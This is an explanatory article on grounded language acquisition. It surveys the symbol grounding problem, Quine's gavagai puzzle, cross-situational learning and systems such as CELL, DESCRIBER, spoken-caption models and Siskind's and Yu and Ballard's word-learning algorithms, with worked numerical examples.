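# Grounded Language Acquisition: How Machines Learn Word Meanings from Perception and Action

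## What does it mean to learn a language from the world, and why is it hard?

Grounded language acquisition means working out what words and sentences mean from the situations in which people use them. Children do this before they can ask for a definition. In artificial intelligence, the phrase also names a line of research, under way since the 1990s, in which a program receives language together with some record of its surroundings, such as camera images, a log of events in a game, or the path somebody walked. The program has to connect the two without anyone stating the connection. Researchers use "grounding" for this link between a word or sentence and the things, properties, events or actions it is about. In simple examples from *Grounding words in perception and action* (Roy, 2005), a system might ground "round" in the visual features of round things, "push" in the control of a motor,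 and "heavy" in the sense of touch. A word's referent is the thing or event it picks out on a particular occasion.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines characters using other characters, which have their own entries, so the learner never reaches anything they understand.

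Harnad thought that learning Chinese from the dictionary as a second language would be very hard, though perhaps not hopeless. Scholars who decipher ancient languages manage something close to it by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Somebody learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language would have nothing to draw on, and Harnad thought that task impossible. He also thought it the better picture of a computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how such symbols could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who read its output.

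Harnad argued that attaching a camera to a system leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved, because the system must still work out which parts of the camera's input a symbol refers to. To use the word "horse" correctly, a learner must detect the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and it has to learn to detect most such features from experience. Once it has connected some words to the world this way, it can learn others through descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". For example, a learner that understands "horse" and "young" could learn "foal" from a sentence, without seeing one. Harnad therefore required only some words to be connected directly to the world, enough to keep definitions from leading only to other words. Researchers still dispute whether a system trained on enough text could do without any such connection.

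### Gavagai

Contact with the world does not settle meaning either. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, with no interpreter. A rabbit scurries by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". He tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting when the speaker agrees. Even if every test comes out as he expects, the word might still apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of rabbits, because these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. To tell these meanings apart, the linguist would have to ask whether this is the *same* gavagai as that, or whether there are one or two of them here, but to ask this he would already need to know how the language expresses sameness and number.

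According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct, not just that the correct one is hard to discover.

People who study word learning mostly set that claim aside and use "gavagai" for a milder puzzle, which is whether the word refers to the rabbit, its ears or the grass. The review *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (2023) describes this ambiguity as a problem only for a learner who considers a single situation. Over many situations, people will sometimes say the word when there is no grass, but the rabbit will always be there. More scenes can therefore rule out the grass, but they can't rule out undetached rabbit parts, which are present whenever a rabbit is.

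Something other than the data has to narrow down what a word could mean. Quine remarked that a linguist who takes a word to mean a whole rabbit is assuming that the speakers are enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Children may well start with a similar bias. A program gets its bias from its designers, who usually decide before training what sorts of things a word can mean. This help is easy to miss when a program is described as learning "without supervision".

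### Four practical difficulties

After ruling out the philosopher's stranger candidates for a word's meaning, a learner still faces four difficulties. It helps to distinguish them, because researchers often design an experiment to remove three and tackle the one that remains.

As Roy notes, natural speech has no equivalent of the spaces between printed words, so a child who hears "lookattheball" must discover that "ball" is a unit before working out what it means. A program that learns from typed text skips this step.

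Finding the referent is hard because there are usually many candidates. A kitchen holds dozens of objects, each with a colour, a shape and parts, and several things may be happening at once. Experiments tend to have far fewer candidates. Chen and Mooney (2008), in *Learning to Sportscast*, trained a program on typed commentary about simulated football, and paired each comment with every event their software logged in the preceding five seconds. Each comment was paired with an average of 2.2 to 2.8 events, depending on the match, and a maximum of 12.

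People also talk about things that are not there. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often speech matches what a child sees, in 325 hours of speech from head-camera recordings of 19 children between 5 and 36 months old. The study used CLIP, a neural network that rates how well a text fits an image, to compare each utterance with the frames recorded as it was spoken. On average, only 12.64% of utterances closely matched what was in view, with some families near 16% and others near 8%. A typical poor match was a remark about the cows the child would see when they went back to Ohio.

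The figure is an estimate, with errors in both directions. "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly well in a kitchen where no fork was visible. But the method doesn't count an object that comes into view just after it is named, and *Objects Before Words* (2026) reports that named things missing from the paired frame are often present within a short window around it. Another measure supports the general picture. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) compares real pairings of speech and image with shuffled ones. Captioned photographs score far above the shuffled pairs, while everyday video from a child's viewpoint scores close to them. Even in sports commentary, which should be about the here and now, about a fifth of the comments in Chen and Mooney's data had no correct match among the events paired with them. One of these was "Purple team is very sloppy today", which no logged event could express.

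The learner must also generalise from a few cases. After correctly linking "dog" to one animal, it has to extend the word to golden retrievers and Chihuahuas but not to cows, in an example from Tan and colleagues. Context also shifts a word's boundaries. Roy points out that the colour of red wine might be called purple in a discussion of paint. Whole sentences are difficult because people vary their wording. In the football commentary, "Pink1", "PinkG" and "pink goalie" all refer to the same player.

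### Comparing one situation with another

Cross-situational learning means finding a word's meaning by comparing the situations in which people use it. Smith and Yu (2008) describe the simplest case as two words, two objects and two informative trials in a row. Suppose a learner hears "ball dog" while seeing a ball and a dog, and later hears "ball shoe" while seeing a ball and a shoe. Suppose also that each word names one of the objects present and that different words name different objects.

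| Word | Possible referents after "ball dog" | Possible referents after "ball shoe" as well |
|---|---|---|
| "ball" | ball or dog | ball |
| "dog" | ball or dog | dog |
| "shoe" | not yet heard | shoe |

In the first scene, "ball" and "dog" could each refer to either the ball or the dog. In the later scene, "ball" could refer to the ball or the shoe, and only the ball appears in both scenes, so "ball" must refer to it. Since the ball already has a name, "dog" must refer to the dog and "shoe" to the shoe.

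Comparing the scenes reveals only the meaning of "ball". The learner has heard "dog" and "shoe" just once each, and infers their meanings by assuming that two words do not share a referent. Without that assumption, "dog" could still mean the ball.

The method is also fragile. If the ball rolls under the sofa and the dog wanders in before the later scene, the learner hears "ball shoe" but sees a dog and a shoe. The dog is now the only object common to both scenes, so a learner using strict elimination concludes that "ball" means dog, with no sign of the error. Because everyday speech is often about absent things, a learner can't permanently rule out a candidate after one mismatch. It has to keep a running tally of which words and things occur together and tolerate exceptions, as formal models of cross-situational learning do in various ways.

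### Representing and scoring the meaning of a sentence

A language is more than a list of words and their referents. "Pink8 passes to Pink11" and "Pink11 passes to Pink8" contain the same words but describe different events. To capture such differences, researchers often use a meaning representation, a formal expression of a sentence's meaning. The first sentence could be represented as pass(Pink8, Pink11), where the first name is the passer and the second is the receiver.

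A semantic parser is a program that turns a sentence into a meaning representation. A good parser would return pass(Pink8, Pink11) for both "Pink8 passes to Pink11" and "Pink8 kicks to Pink11", since in this commentary the two wordings can describe the same event.

The usual score for a parser is F1, which combines precision (how much of the output is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the program finds). Imagine ten comments, each with a known correct meaning. A parser offers a meaning for eight of them and gets six right. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

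F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a parser can't score well by answering only a few comments. A parser that answered one comment correctly and ignored the other nine would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but the F1 would be about 0.18.

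### How much the learner is told

Experiments in this field differ greatly in how much of the answer comes with the training data. From most help to least, the main arrangements are these:

- Sentences annotated with meanings. An expert writes pass(Pink8, Pink11) beside "Pink8 passes to Pink11", and the learner has only to work out how the parts of the sentence correspond to the parts of the formula.
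- Sentences paired with several candidate meanings. The same comment comes with a kick, a pass and a stoppage, and nobody marks which of them it describes.
- Sentences paired with actions. "Go to the chair" comes with a trace, the recorded sequence of actions that a person took, such as two steps forward. The trace does not show whether the words meant "take two steps", "go as far as the chair" or "go to the end of the hall".
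- Feedback on success alone. The learner tries something and finds out only whether the result was right.

Everything below the top item is weak supervision, which is training data that narrows down the right answer without stating it. Researchers moved down the scale partly to reduce annotation work. Mooney (2008), in *Learning to Connect Language and Perception*, explains that annotation becomes harder as the meanings become deeper, which had limited his own earlier parsers to narrow uses such as database questions. Researchers also moved down the scale because children learn language without being given the formulas.

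Two tasks at the same place on this scale can still differ in difficulty. In *Learning Language Semantics from Ambiguous Supervision*, Kate and Mooney (2007) gave their program several candidate meanings for each sentence, exactly one of which was correct. The football commentary also paired sentences with candidate meanings, but sometimes none of them was correct.

A learner can also get help from a predefined inventory of possible meanings. In the football experiment, a rule-based program turned the match log into events, and Chen and Mooney wrote the grammar of the formal language by hand. Their learner was given no link between the symbol *pass* and the English word "pass"; the English names were there for human readers. But it did not have to discover that a football match divides into passes, kicks and turnovers. The inventory ruled out candidates like Quine's rabbit parts, even though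 the pairing between language and events was weak.

### From words to sentences to instructions

The early systems learned single words or short phrases from something close to raw perception. Roy and Pentland's 2002 model learned names of toys from recordings of mothers talking to their infants, and other programs linked nouns to objects or captions to regions of a picture. Surveying this work in 2008, Mooney found its language quite restrictive. His group replaced the camera with a simulator that supplied the events directly, which let them work on whole sentences. Researchers next turned to instructions, which connect to the world differently. As Chen and Mooney explained in later work, a description of events can be grounded in a log of those events, while an instruction maps to actions such as navigating to a destination. Instructions also give a learner evidence that commentary does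 not, because the learner can watch somebody carry one out, or try it and see where it ends up.

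## How can a machine find words in raw speech and link them to what it sees?

A machine that learns from raw speech has to discover both where the words are and what they mean. It can find the words first and then look for their meanings. Roy and Pentland (2002), in *Learning words from sights and sounds*, tackled both problems together, on the idea that what a learner sees can help it divide up what it hears. If a stretch of sound often occurs while a ball is in view, it is probably a word meaning "ball". Their system, CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), builds a lexicon in which each entry links a stretch of speech to a shape.

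### Comparing sounds and comparing shapes

People never say a word exactly the same way twice, so CELL needs a way to recognize when two recordings contain the same word. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. Every 10 milliseconds, the network takes a short slice of sound and outputs probabilities for silence and for each English phoneme, a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another. In a test on individual slices, the phoneme with the highest probability was correct slightly less than 60% of the time. Most of the confusions are between similar sounds, though, so two recordings of "ball" still produce similar outputs.

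CELL uses these probabilities to find the most likely sequence of phonemes and the boundaries between them. Any stretch that begins and ends at a boundary and contains a vowel is a candidate word. "Look at the ball" yields "ball", but also "the ball", "at the" and "kat". To compare two candidates, CELL builds a small statistical model of each and calculates how likely each model is to produce the other candidate's sound.

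To compare shapes, CELL finds each object's outline. For every pair of points on it, CELL records the distance between them, relative to the object's size, and the angle between the edges there. It collects these measurements in a histogram, which stays much the same if the object moves, comes closer or turns within the plane of the picture. A shoe looks different from the front than from the side, so CELL stores 15 histograms from different viewpoints and compares two objects by their four best-matching views. Shape is still a rough guide to what kind of toy an object is, because two trucks can differ more than a horse and a dog. Using a single cut-off to decide whether two toys are the same kind gets 30.2% of comparisons wrong.

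### Looking for repetition

CELL keeps the last five utterances in short-term memory, each with the object that was in view. When a new utterance arrives, CELL compares every candidate word in it with every candidate in the other stored utterances. If two candidates sound alike and their objects have similar shapes, CELL copies the sound and the shape into long-term memory as a possible word and its meaning.

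The memory is small because the computation needed for this exhaustive search grows quickly with the memory's size. A small memory is enough because adults repeat themselves when they play with infants, and may say "ball" several times in half a minute. Roy and Pentland checked this on transcripts from 20 other families, which contained 615 different words for things a learner could perceive. Of those words, 21.6% recurred within a window of five utterances. Widening the window to 20 utterances raised the figure only to 27.5%.

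Many of the pairings that reach long-term memory are wrong. A caregiver talking about a ball also repeats "the", so CELL may pair "the" with the ball. CELL needs a further test to remove such pairings.

### Mutual information

The test takes one stored pairing, such as a recording of "dog" with the shape of a toy dog, and sets a radius around the sound and another around the shape. Each radius is the amount of variation CELL will allow. Every pairing in long-term memory then either falls within the sound radius (A = 1) or doesn't (A = 0), and either falls within the shape radius (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0). Mutual information measures how much knowing one of these facts reduces uncertainty about the other:

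I(A; V) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(A=i, V=j) × log₂ [ P(A=i, V=j) / (P(A=i) × P(V=j)) ]

The sum has four terms because i and j can each be 0 or 1. The fraction in each term is how often that combination of i and j occurs, divided by how often it would occur if sound and shape were unrelated.

Suppose long-term memory holds 100 pairings, of which 10 match "dog" by sound, 10 match the toy dog by shape and 8 match by both. That leaves 2 that match by sound alone, 2 by shape alone and 88 by neither.

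| Match | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and shape | 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.240 |
| Sound only | 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | −0.043 |
| Shape only | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | −0.043 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.105 |

The total is about 0.26 bits. If only 1 pairing matched in both sound and shape, the shares would be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, the same as for unrelated sounds and shapes. Every fraction would then equal 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the mutual information would be 0.

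This is why CELL keeps "dog", which occurs mostly with toy dogs, and drops "yeah". A caregiver may well say "yeah" twice in five utterances while holding one toy, which is enough to get the word into long-term memory. But the other recordings of "yeah" stored there are paired with many different toys, so the word is almost useless for predicting the shape in view.

CELL also searches for the combination of radii that gives the highest mutual information. If it widened the sound radius in the example until 30 pairings matched, including words like "doll", and 9 of those had the right shape, the score would fall to 0.13 bits. If it narrowed the radius until only 2 recordings of "dog" matched, both with the right shape, the score would be 0.07 bits, because most of the dogs would then have no matching word. The best sound radius covers the various ways of saying "dog" and little else. Roy and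 Pentland plotted the score against both radii and found a sharp peak for "dog" and a low, flat surface for "yeah".

When the peak is above a fixed threshold that the researchers chose by experiment, CELL makes the pairing a permanent entry and deletes the stored pairings that the entry covers. Once the memory fills up, CELL also deletes old pairings that have not led to an entry.

Roy (2002) pointed out in *Learning Visually Grounded Words and Syntax of Natural Spoken Language* that CELL could just as well treat a shape as the label for a sound, because mutual information is the same in both directions. CELL learns that the word "dog" and dogs go together, but not that "dog" is a name for them.

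### Six caregivers and 42 toys

To test CELL, Roy and Pentland recorded six caregivers playing with their infants, who were between 8 and 11 months old. They used 42 toys, six from each of seven classes: balls, dogs, shoes, keys, horses, cars and trucks. In each of six sessions, a caregiver took seven toys out of a box one at a time, played with each and put it away in another box. Nobody asked the caregivers to teach words. Each caregiver produced about 1,300 utterances of around five words, and only about 8% of the words named a shape that CELL could represent. An utterance could also name something other than the toy in play, as when one caregiver playing with a toy dog said, "He's gonna hide behind my shoe".

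CELL learned from each caregiver's speech separately. The researchers judged its 15 highest-scoring entries by hand, leaving out imitations of barking and engine noises because their boundaries were too hard to place. For comparison, they ran a version that ignored the toys and kept the stretches of sound that recurred most often.

| Measure | An entry passes if | CELL | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
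| Segmentation | it starts and ends at English word boundaries | 28% | 7% |
| Word discovery | it is one English word, allowing for an article, an inflection or errors in the first and last consonants | 72% | 31% |
| Meaning | it passes word discovery and has the right visual match | 57% | 13% |

The word discovery result is the best evidence for the idea behind CELL. Seeing the toys more than doubled the share of entries that were single words, even though this measure ignores meaning. The version without vision tended to pick up frequent phrases such as "what you gonna do". The comparison on meaning is less informative, because that version had no method for learning meanings and kept whichever toy was present when it stored the sound. The version without vision also found some words that CELL missed, including "go", "yes", "no" and "baby". Roy and Pentland suggested that infants might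 use both strategies, finding some words by repetition alone and working out their meanings later.

The averages combine very different results for different caregivers. Accuracy on meaning was 84%, 80%, 67%, 42%, 42% and 25%, with the same settings for every caregiver. For one caregiver, the sound-only version scored higher on segmentation, at 33% to 20%. Each caregiver had at most 15 entries, so a single entry can change a score by 7 percentage points or more.

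The scores also count entries, and several entries can be for the same word. For the caregiver with the best results, CELL's 11 correct entries covered only seven words: "shoe", "fire", "truck", "dog", "doggie", "key" and "ball". "Key" appeared three times, and there was no entry for a horse or a car. "Fire" was counted as correct because CELL had linked it to a fire truck. The researchers looked only at the top entries, so the percentages measure precision and don't show how many of the toy names in the recordings CELL failed to learn.

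### How raw was the input?

Roy and Pentland wrote that their model, CELL, could process sensor data "without the need for human transcription or labeling". This is a fair description of the word-learning stage, since CELL received no transcripts of the caregivers' speech and started with no words or toy categories. But people had already done a good deal of preparatory work before that stage.

The phoneme network had learned from a standard collection of American English recordings with phonetic transcriptions. Roy (2003) acknowledged this in a footnote in *Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition*, and reported 69.4% accuracy on the collection's standard test. He justified this training by noting that six-month-old infants can already tell apart the phonemes of their language. That is a reasonable starting point for a model of word learning, but infants learn to do this without transcripts.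 CELL therefore shows how a learner might find words once it has phonemes. Using it for an untranscribed language would have required either a new phoneme network or accepting a poorer match.

The visual input was further from an infant's experience. CELL processed photographs of the toys rather than video of the play sessions. A camera on a robotic arm photographed each toy alone, against a plain background, from 209 positions. The researchers then paired each utterance with 15 images of whichever toy was out of its box at the time, so CELL never had to choose among the things in a room. This pairing may have made the task harder in one respect, because the infants were not always looking at the toy, and caregivers may have talked about it less when they noticed an infant looking elsewhere.

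Shape was also the only property that CELL could represent in this experiment, so it could not link "red" to a colour. Roy and Pentland said that this left Quine's problem of endless possible meanings unaddressed. For example, they counted it as correct when CELL linked "lace" to a shoe, although CELL represented only whole objects and so could not learn that a lace is part of a shoe. In earlier experiments by Roy, CELL had learned words for colours as well as shapes.

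Even with this help, CELL still had to find the few words that named a toy among error-filled phonemes, and to recognise the same word and the same kind of toy when they varied. It did this for a handful of nouns.

### From words to phrases

Roy's next system, DESCRIBER, learned to put words together. It worked with computer-generated pictures of ten rectangles that varied in size, position and colour. One person described a marked rectangle in each of about 500 pictures, and somebody transcribed the descriptions by hand. DESCRIBER therefore started from separate written words and did not have to find words in raw speech, which most of CELL was designed to do.

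It learned in six stages:

1. It grouped words into classes, using the fact that words in the same description probably describe different properties, along with similarities in what the words described. One class contained "light", "white" and "dark".
2. It chose the visual features that mattered for each class. For "light", "white" and "dark", these were the amounts of blue and green.
3. It estimated the typical values of those features for each word, and how much they varied.
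4. It learned the order of word classes within a noun phrase, as in "large red square".
5. It used descriptions with two noun phrases to learn spatial terms such as "above" and "to the left of".
6. It learned how to join noun phrases with those terms.

Word classes let the system produce phrases it had not encountered. After learning from "large blue square", it could produce "small red rectangle" if it had put the corresponding words in the same classes. If a description would also fit another rectangle in the picture, the system added a landmark, as in "The dark green rectangle above the light green rectangle".

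Four people picked out the right rectangle 81.3% of the time from DESCRIBER's spoken descriptions of new pictures, and 89.8% of the time from the human trainer's descriptions. This is a good result for a learner with 500 examples, though the pictures contained only rectangles. Roy had not yet programmed DESCRIBER to understand descriptions, so it could only produce them.

### Learning from spoken captions

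Later researchers returned to untranscribed speech and removed the phoneme network. Harwath, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input*, trained a model on 402,385 photographs, each with a recording of someone describing it. The recordings averaged about ten seconds and 20 words. The model received only the pixels, the sound, and which recording belonged with which photograph.

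One neural network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each small region. Another turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of time. Multiplying each region's vector by each moment's vector gives a grid of similarity scores, which the researchers called a matchmap. In the most successful version, the model takes the score of the best-matching region at each moment and averages these scores over the whole recording.

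The training method was a form of contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Let S(I, A) be the overall similarity between a photograph I and its recording A, and let A′ be a recording that describes some other photograph. The penalty is:

max(0, S(I, A′) − S(I, A) + 1)

If the right recording scores 3 and the wrong one 2.5, the penalty is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the right recording is ahead by at least 1. A similar penalty compares the right photograph with a wrong one. The formula has no terms for words or objects, but a model can reduce the penalty by finding sounds that predict what is in a picture, the same regularity that CELL searched for.

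The model could learn to match speech to photographs without human labels, but it did much better with them. Given a spoken caption and 1,000 photographs, it placed the right one in its top ten 31.4% of the time, against 1% by chance. Training the image network on labelled photographs first raised this to 60.4%. Versions that used automatic transcripts instead of sound reached 54.7% without the labelled photographs and 70.1% with them.

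The researchers also tested whether the model connected individual words to the right part of a picture. For 100 hand-picked word-object pairs, they compared the region the model highlighted with the object's true outline. The score was the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they covered together, so a perfect match would score 1. The average was 0.18 without labelled photographs and 0.23 with them. The model often found roughly the right place but did not match the object's outline well.

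This model had far less built into it than CELL and had to handle whole scenes, but its speakers talked much more about what was in view. They were describing photographs, whereas 92% of the words in Roy and Pentland's recordings named no shape in view.

In *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, Räsänen (2026) reviewed what models of this type learn. Information about phonemes is clearest in the early layers of the speech network, about syllables in the middle layers, and about words in the deeper layers. Some word boundaries also become detectable in the network's activity, although the network is not trained to find them. This supports Roy and Pentland's view that a learner can find words while learning meanings. The models are much better with nouns than with verbs, probably because actions are hard to see in still photographs. In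 *Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"*, Hamilton and Zisserman (2024) used video instead of photographs to train a model that learned to locate both the things that words name and the sources of other sounds.

### Where speech models stand in 2026

Large speech models can learn a great deal from sound alone by predicting hidden parts of recordings. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) examined two widely used models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They trained a simple classifier to identify the word being spoken from a model's internal state at a single moment. At the best layers, the classifier was right somewhat more than 90% of the time. It still did well after the researchers subtracted information about the current phoneme, so the models encode something about whole words as well as their sounds.

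That classifier had labelled examples to learn from. When Huo and Dunbar used an unsupervised method to divide speech into words from HuBERT's internal states, its F1 was only about 0.17. The states contain the information, but extracting the words without labels remains hard. This task is more demanding than CELL's because it requires finding every word in a recording, not just a few good ones.

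Vision can still help, and one recent method uses a similar idea to CELL. *Connecting Speech to Words through Images* (Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) starts with photographs and spoken descriptions of them, and uses image-captioning programs to write captions for the photographs. To find the spoken word for "car", the method gathers the recordings whose photographs have "car" in their captions and looks for stretches of sound that recur across them. It returned ten stretches for each of 100 English words, and 67.1% of the stretches overlapped sufficiently with the right word. A neural network trained for the task scored 44.4%. The method reached 91.7% when it used transcripts instead of captions to select the recordings.

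*Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026), from the same group, used English captions to find words in Hindi speech. To find the Hindi word for "car", for example, the method now also subtracts matches with recordings about photographs that do not show a car. This removes common Hindi auxiliary verbs for the same reason that mutual information removed "yeah" in CELL, and it raised accuracy from 23.6% to 49.9%. Accuracy with transcripts was 89.8%, so most of the remaining errors come from differences between what the captions mention and what people say. For example, Hindi speakers often said "game" or mentioned the players where English speakers named the sport.

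Subtraction can't separate things that nearly always appear together. Most of the photographs involving fire showed fire trucks or fire stations, and the method matched "fire" to the Hindi word for "extinguish". The captioning programs often wrote "body of water", so it matched "body" to words for water and river. As with CELL, the claim to work without text needs some qualification, because although the method requires no Hindi transcripts, it relies on captioning programs that had already learned to describe pictures in English.

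In *VeS*, Raj (2025) trained a model without text, using 4.83 million stretches of speech from India, labelled with 83 languages and dialects, and their paired images. Like the best version of Harwath and colleagues' model, it scores a match by finding the best image region for each moment of speech. Out of 5,000 images, it ranked the right one first 9.9% of the time. Averaging each image and recording into a single vector before comparing them gave 6.2%, and chance would be 0.02%. The model has clearly learned connections between speech and images across many languages, but it is far from reliable.

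The largest systems rely heavily on text. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a family of models trained with machine-written captions for about 100 million clips. A company that wants a capable system has little reason to avoid text. Learning without text matters most for languages that have no writing system or few transcripts, and for understanding how infants learn.

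Models of infant learning mainly lack realistic data. Räsänen notes that most of them learn from audiobooks or image captions, while infants hear conversation over household noise. In 2024, Lavechin and colleagues trained a sound-only model on recordings from children's homes, and it lost the native-language advantage that the same model had shown after training on audiobooks. It regained part of that advantage when they gave it help, such as a way to separate speech from other sounds. Models trained on head-camera video have mostly avoided this difficulty by using transcripts. *EgoBabyVLM*, which takes this approach, acknowledges that transcripts remove the need to find word boundaries, cope with different pronunciations and tell who is speaking. As of March 2026, Räsänen knew of no study that had used real sound and video from children's lives together at a realistic scale.

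Khorrami and Räsänen (2025) made the closest attempt to match the amount of evidence an infant gets. They trained a model on photographs with spoken captions, but limited how often it heard the names of 80 common objects to the rates other researchers had measured in homes. The photographs showed several things, so the model had to work out which one each word named. With the equivalent of two to six months of this experience, it began to recognise words and connect them to objects, but only if it had first spent a simulated six months learning from speech alone.

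## How does a learner settle which of several things a word refers to?

A learner in an ordinary room has to choose between objects in view together, such as a ball and a dog, which CELL never had to do. Strict elimination can narrow the choice, but a single misleading scene can rule out the correct meaning, so a workable method needs a way to recover.

### Elimination with a way to recover

Siskind (1996), in *A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings*, turned elimination into an algorithm that could learn verbs as well as names. The algorithm receives each sentence as an unordered set of words, along with a list of meanings that a listener might guess from the situation. These meanings are formulas built from symbols such as CAUSE, GO and **ball**.

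For each word, the algorithm keeps two sets of symbols. The possible set holds every symbol that could still be part of the word's meaning, and the necessary set holds those that must be. At the start, the possible set contains every symbol and the necessary set is empty. As the algorithm processes new sentences, it removes symbols from the possible set and adds symbols to the necessary set until the two match.

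Siskind's main example begins partway through this process. The algorithm receives "John took the ball" with three candidate meanings:

- CAUSE(**John**, GO(**ball**, TO(**John**))), in which John makes the ball come to him
- WANT(**John**, **ball**)
- CAUSE(**John**, GO(PART-OF(LEFT(**arm**), **John**), TO(**ball**))), in which John moves his left arm to the ball

| Word | Necessary before | Possible before | Both sets afterwards |
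|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | **John** | **John**, **ball** | **John** |
| "took" | CAUSE | CAUSE, WANT, GO, TO, **arm** | CAUSE, GO, TO |
| "the" | nothing | WANT, **arm** | nothing |
| "ball" | **ball** | **ball**, **arm** | **ball** |

The algorithm gets from the old sets to the new ones in four steps:

1. It discards the WANT meaning, because "took" must contribute CAUSE. It discards the arm meaning, because none of the words could contribute LEFT or PART-OF.
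2. The surviving meaning contains neither WANT nor **arm**, so it removes both from the possible sets.
3. The surviving meaning does contain GO and TO. Only "took" could supply them, so they become necessary for "took".
4. The symbol **ball** occurs once in the meaning, and the word "ball" already accounts for it. "John" therefore can't include it.

The algorithm still has to arrange the three symbols for "took". They could form CAUSE(x, GO(y, TO(z))), with three participants, or CAUSE(x, GO(y, TO(x))), where the thing ends up with whoever caused the movement. The sentence names only John and the ball, so only the second arrangement, with two participants, can produce its meaning.

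This reasoning fails if the list of candidate meanings omits the right one. Suppose the algorithm receives "John lifted the ball" paired with the correct meaning, and then "Mary lifted the ball" paired only with WANT(**Mary**, **ball**). The two meanings share only the symbol **ball**, so the algorithm wrongly rules out CAUSE, GO and UP as parts of the meaning of "lifted". A word with two senses causes the same problem. The meanings of "Mary left school" and "John hit Mary's left arm" share nothing that "left" could mean.

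Siskind handled both problems with one mechanism. When no combination of known senses fits a sentence, the algorithm adds new senses to as few of its words as possible. It keeps the senses it later uses to interpret other sentences and periodically deletes the rest. In one example, the algorithm receives "John danced with Susan at the party" while John is dancing with Betty, and "Susan" loses its correct meaning. When no known senses fit a later sentence, "John kissed Susan at the party", the algorithm adds a new sense for "Susan" and eventually deletes the damaged one.

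A learner should add as few new word senses as possible, because otherwise it could explain any input. Siskind (1997), in *Learning Word-to-Meaning Mappings*, pointed out that a learner could treat every sentence as noise and learn no words, or give each word a new meaning every time it occurred.

No collection of real speech came with meanings in this form, so Siskind tested the algorithm on random sentences made from invented words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the algorithm needed about as many sentences to learn 95% of the words whether each sentence came with 10 candidate meanings or 100. After about 4,000 sentences, it could learn most new words from one or two occurrences. In the largest test, with 10,000 words and 16,800 senses, it had learned 13,560 correct senses and 2,052 wrong ones after 1,440,945 sentences.

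These results probably make the problem look easier than it is. The wrong meanings came mostly from other random sentences, so they rarely recurred with the same word, whereas in a kitchen a spoon and a bowl often appear together. Siskind also chose the 5% noise rate in the largest test arbitrarily. He cited a finding that as many as 49% of the utterances children hear are not about the here and now, and assumed that a child could often guess what those were about.

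### Word learning as translation

Yu and Ballard replaced elimination with probabilities, using a method from machine translation. A translation program can learn from pairs of English and French sentences without anyone marking which words correspond. If "dog" and "chien" keep appearing in paired sentences, they probably translate each other. Yu and Ballard treated the objects in a scene as a sentence in a "meaning language" and looked for the words that translated them.

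The difficulty is circular. A learner that knew the translations could work out which word went with which object in each scene, and a learner that knew the pairings could count them to get the translations. Expectation maximisation (EM) starts with arbitrary probabilities and alternates between the two calculations. Yu (2005), in *The emergence of links between lexical acquisition and object categorization*, sets out the steps. In a simplified version, p(w | o) is the probability of using word w for object o:

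- Expectation step: in each scene, divide each word's credit among the objects present, in proportion to p(w | o).
- Maximisation step: set p(w | o) to the credit that o received from w, divided by all the credit that o received.

In the earlier pair of scenes, "ball dog" comes with a ball and a dog, and "ball shoe" with a ball and a shoe. Every probability starts at 1/3. In the first round, the learner splits each word's credit equally between the two objects present. BALL receives 1/2 from "ball" in each scene, 1/2 from "dog" and 1/2 from "shoe", for a total of 2. So p("ball" | BALL) = 1/2, and "dog" and "shoe" get 1/4 each. DOG receives 1/2 from "ball" and 1/2 from "dog", so each word has a probability of 1/2.

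In the next round, "ball" still splits its credit equally, because its probability is 1/2 for both objects in each scene. But "dog" now has a probability of 1/4 for BALL and 1/2 for DOG, so it gives 1/3 of its credit to BALL and 2/3 to DOG. "Shoe" likewise gives 1/3 to BALL. The new probabilities are:

p("ball" | BALL) = 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 3/5

p("dog" | DOG) = (2/3) / (1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7

| Probability of | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
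|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" for BALL | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "dog" for BALL | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "dog" for DOG | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| "ball" for DOG | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

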